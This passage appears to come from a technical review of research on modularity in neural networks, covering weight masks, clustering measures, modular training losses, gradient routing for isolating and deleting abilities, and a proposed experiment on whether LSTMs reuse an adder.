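In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for specialisation within a single task. They showed networks four images, each with two shapes. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth. A network could solve this by using one detector for "inside" and another for "touching", or by learning the combination as a single pattern.

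The networks had to reach at least 90 per cent accuracy, and all those that qualified exceeded 99 per cent. For each subroutine, Lepori and colleagues learned a mask that selected weights, using a version of the task that depended only on that subroutine. They then tested the selected weights alone, and the network without them, on two sets of examples. The odd image broke the "inside" condition in one set and the "touching" condition in the other. If the network had separate detectors, removing the weights for "inside" should lower accuracy more on the first set than on the second. If it had learned a single pattern, accuracy should fall equally on both.

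They ran the same test with two other pairs of visual rules and with grammatical agreement in sentences. They trained three networks for each task and repeated the mask search three times for each subroutine in each network. The results generally favored separate subroutines, both in ResNet-50 and in a small version of BERT, but the strength of the evidence varied. In networks that judged the number of shapes and whether they touched, the weights for touching formed a small separate subnetwork, while those for number were more spread out.

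Running the same search on networks with random weights served as a control. Three sets of results, including the weak one for number, did not differ significantly from this control. A mask search can thus produce apparent structure by itself, as a strong probe or alignment map can. The remaining results did differ from the control, so ordinary training can give at least some jobs their own weights. Starting from pretrained weights made the separation more consistent in BERT but did not clearly help in vision.

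These results are consistent with the two adders, because Lepori and colleagues tested whether networks use different weights for different jobs, not whether they reuse the same weights when a job recurs. Their networks did apply the same detector to all four images, but only because the researchers had designed them to process each image with the same weights.

### Clusters in the weight graph

Unlike masks, clustering does not require the researcher to name the jobs in advance. It treats neurons as points in a graph and the weights between them as connections, then looks for groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. One common measure, the normalised cut, is low when separating the groups would cut only a small share of each group's total connection strength.

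*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), by Lange and colleagues, applies another measure, the modularity score Q, to similarities between units. Q is the share of total connection strength that lies within groups, minus the share expected if the connections were random. For two equal groups with no connections between them, Q is 1 − ½ = ½. Lange and colleagues caution that this meaning of modularity differs from the engineering sense, since a tightly connected group need not do any identifiable job.

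Training alone does not guarantee that a network forms clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compares trained networks with random ones and with copies whose weights have been shuffled. Networks trained on random data that they could not learn became no more clustered, apart from the effect of pruning, which removes small weights and so leaves a sparser graph. Clustering seemed to be a by-product of learning or memorising. A sparse network can score well on clustering just because it has fewer connections to cut, so the right comparison is a shuffled copy with the same number of connections.

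Which units are grouped together also depends on the measure. Lange et al. grouped units by how they depended on the input and, separately, by how they affected the output, and the two groupings had little in common. Dropout can also make a network look more modular under one test and less modular under another. It greatly increased Lange et al.'s modularity scores, but Lepori and colleagues trained without it because it makes networks more robust when a subnetwork is removed, which would have hidden the effect they were looking for.

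### Training for separate clusters

Researchers can also train for clusters directly, which requires neither labelled variables nor a causal model. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a loss and a way of choosing the initial weights that made simple feedforward networks more clustered with little reduction in accuracy.

*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) added a loss that discourages groups of neurons from interacting. Before this training, the groups found in pretrained models were highly entangled. The paper first reported that the loss produced smaller and more distinct circuits, including in small image-classification networks. In a revised version from July 2025, the loss still produced smaller circuits, but the groups did not specialise more in particular tasks. This matters for the comparison with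 probe and causal losses because the network acquired the structure that the loss rewarded without a corresponding division of tasks among the groups.

Another approach gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, point out that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither an ordinary loss nor the usual weight penalties. Ordinary training therefore does not favour placing related neurons close together, but penalising long connections does. On simple tasks, such as computing mathematical formulas, networks trained with this penalty had visible modules that matched parts of the formula. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the penalty to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, and adds methods for finding the modules and working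 out what they do.

### Choosing which weights learn from which data

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the loss alone and control which part of a network learns from each example. For activations a and a mask m of zeros and ones, the next layer receives

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where "stop" leaves the value unchanged but blocks the gradient. The network computes the same answer as before, but only the parts with a mask value of 1 pass the gradient back to the weights behind them. The method needs labels to decide which examples go where, though not a causal model or the value of every variable.

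In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from it. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first half of the code and 5 to 9 only the second, and they penalized large values in the code. A separate decoder trained on the second half alone could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every example of 0 to 4. Splitting the examples would not by itself have kept information about 0 to 4 out of the second half, because a network trained ordinarily on five of the digits can also reconstruct the other five quite well.

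Gradient routing can also affect reuse. Cloud and colleagues compared it with DEMix, which has separate experts for different kinds of text. They trained models on simple stories and tried to isolate, then delete, what the models learned from stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, DEMix's general expert also learned from the unlabelled ones, so deleting the forest expert did not remove the ability. Gradient routing isolated the ability better. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the chosen region begins to help with similar unlabelled stories, so other parts of the network learn less of the same thing, an effect they call absorption. If this happens, it discourages the kind of duplication that Csordás and colleagues found.

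The model performed worse on the remaining stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed. With complete labels, leaving out the forest stories and retraining was the most robust way to prevent the model from relearning them.

A larger test shows how much the interpretation of an ablation depends on timing. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology into a small part of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. They then deleted that part, trained the model briefly on ordinary text, and retrained it on two virology examples.

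| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise in loss after both rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Immediately after the deletion, performance fell more on ordinary text than on virology, so the deleted part was not used only for virology. The difference after retraining suggests that the model could quickly replace what that part had contributed to ordinary text, but not what it had contributed to virology. Both rounds of retraining are therefore part of the evidence for specialisation. Cloud and colleagues also found that the method is sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask values, which makes it hard to isolate an ability without harming the rest of the network.

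### A predictive loss for image generators

An added loss can also affect a network's internal structure without specifying any variables. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that had to produce new combinations of familiar properties. MaskGIT, which divides an image into discrete tokens and learns to predict the missing ones, did poorly on new combinations, while generators that predicted continuous values did much better.

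Farid and colleagues then also trained MaskGIT to predict, from the visible parts of an image, the internal vectors that a slowly updated copy of the model computed for the hidden parts. The added loss was the squared difference between the predicted and actual vectors. This improved performance on new combinations, especially those that differed from every training combination in two properties, though MaskGIT still performed somewhat worse than the continuous models. Maintaining the copy adds some computation to training.

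They also switched off attention heads one at a time and measured the effect on pairs of images that differed in a single property. With the added loss, fewer heads affected several properties. They then used activation patching to find the most influential neurons for each combination, such as a red circle, and measured how many were the same for another combination. The added loss reduced this overlap, most when the combinations differed in both colour and shape.

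These results are evidence of greater specialisation, but less overlap does not always mean more modularity. A red circle and a red square should share the neurons for red, so if their overlap also fell, the network might be reusing those neurons less. Farid and colleagues also always gave the generator descriptions of the properties to draw. In a related model, leaving out a random tenth of these descriptions during training made it worse at drawing new combinations. The model as a whole needed labels, even though the extra loss did not.

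### What researchers measured after training with the losses

No study described here tested whether a probe loss or a causal loss leads a network to reuse weights, and only one tested in detail whether the network's components were separate.

The evidence on probe losses comes from decodability and performance. Zahorodnii did not look for separate subnetworks in the Flappy Bird networks, nor did Dingeto in language models. The independence loss in Steerling-8B acts on representations and does not divide the weights of the layers that compute the concepts.

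Geiger and colleagues judged causal losses by accuracy on new inputs and on swaps. Their results are good evidence that each variable had its own place in the network and affected the answer as intended. In the pointer task, the convolutions already applied the same weights to all four quadrants, so any reuse there came at least partly from the network's design.

Gupta and colleagues came closer to measuring modularity in weights. They aligned variables with whole attention heads and feedforward layers, each of which has its own weights, and recorded how often swapping a component's output changed the answer. Their results show that the ordinary causal loss does not by itself confine a function to the intended components, but the strict loss can. However, their measure is close to what the strict loss minimises, and each network had only one task, so the results provide no evidence about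 whether components would be reused across tasks.

### A decisive comparison

A better experiment would use a task that requires the same operation more than once, in a network that could reuse its weights. Double addition in an LSTM is suitable, because ordinary training is known to produce two adders. Researchers could train networks of the same size on the same data, using either the task loss alone or the task loss plus one other: a probe loss, a causal loss with or without typed swaps, a strict causal loss, or a clustering loss. They would need several runs of each, stopped at similar accuracy, since a network may look simpler because it performs worse.

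After training, researchers could learn a mask for each sum, a + b and c + d, and invert it to remove the weights for that sum. They should run the same mask search on random networks as a control. If one adder served both pairs, removing the weights for a + b would also stop the network from computing c + d. The networks should also perform an unrelated operation, which should still work after the removal if the two sums share an adder and the damage isn't general.

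A second test would change the adder instead of removing it. Researchers could freeze the input and output weights and retrain the rest so that the first sum came out one too high, without training on the second pair. In a network with a shared adder, the second sum should also come out one too high. A third test would leave some pairs of numbers out of c + d during the original training but include them in a + b. A network that reused its adder should add them correctly in both places.

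A causal loss might raise swap accuracy to 100 per cent even if removing a + b still left c + d intact. The two sums would then have separate places in the representation, but the network would still have learned addition twice, once for each sum.
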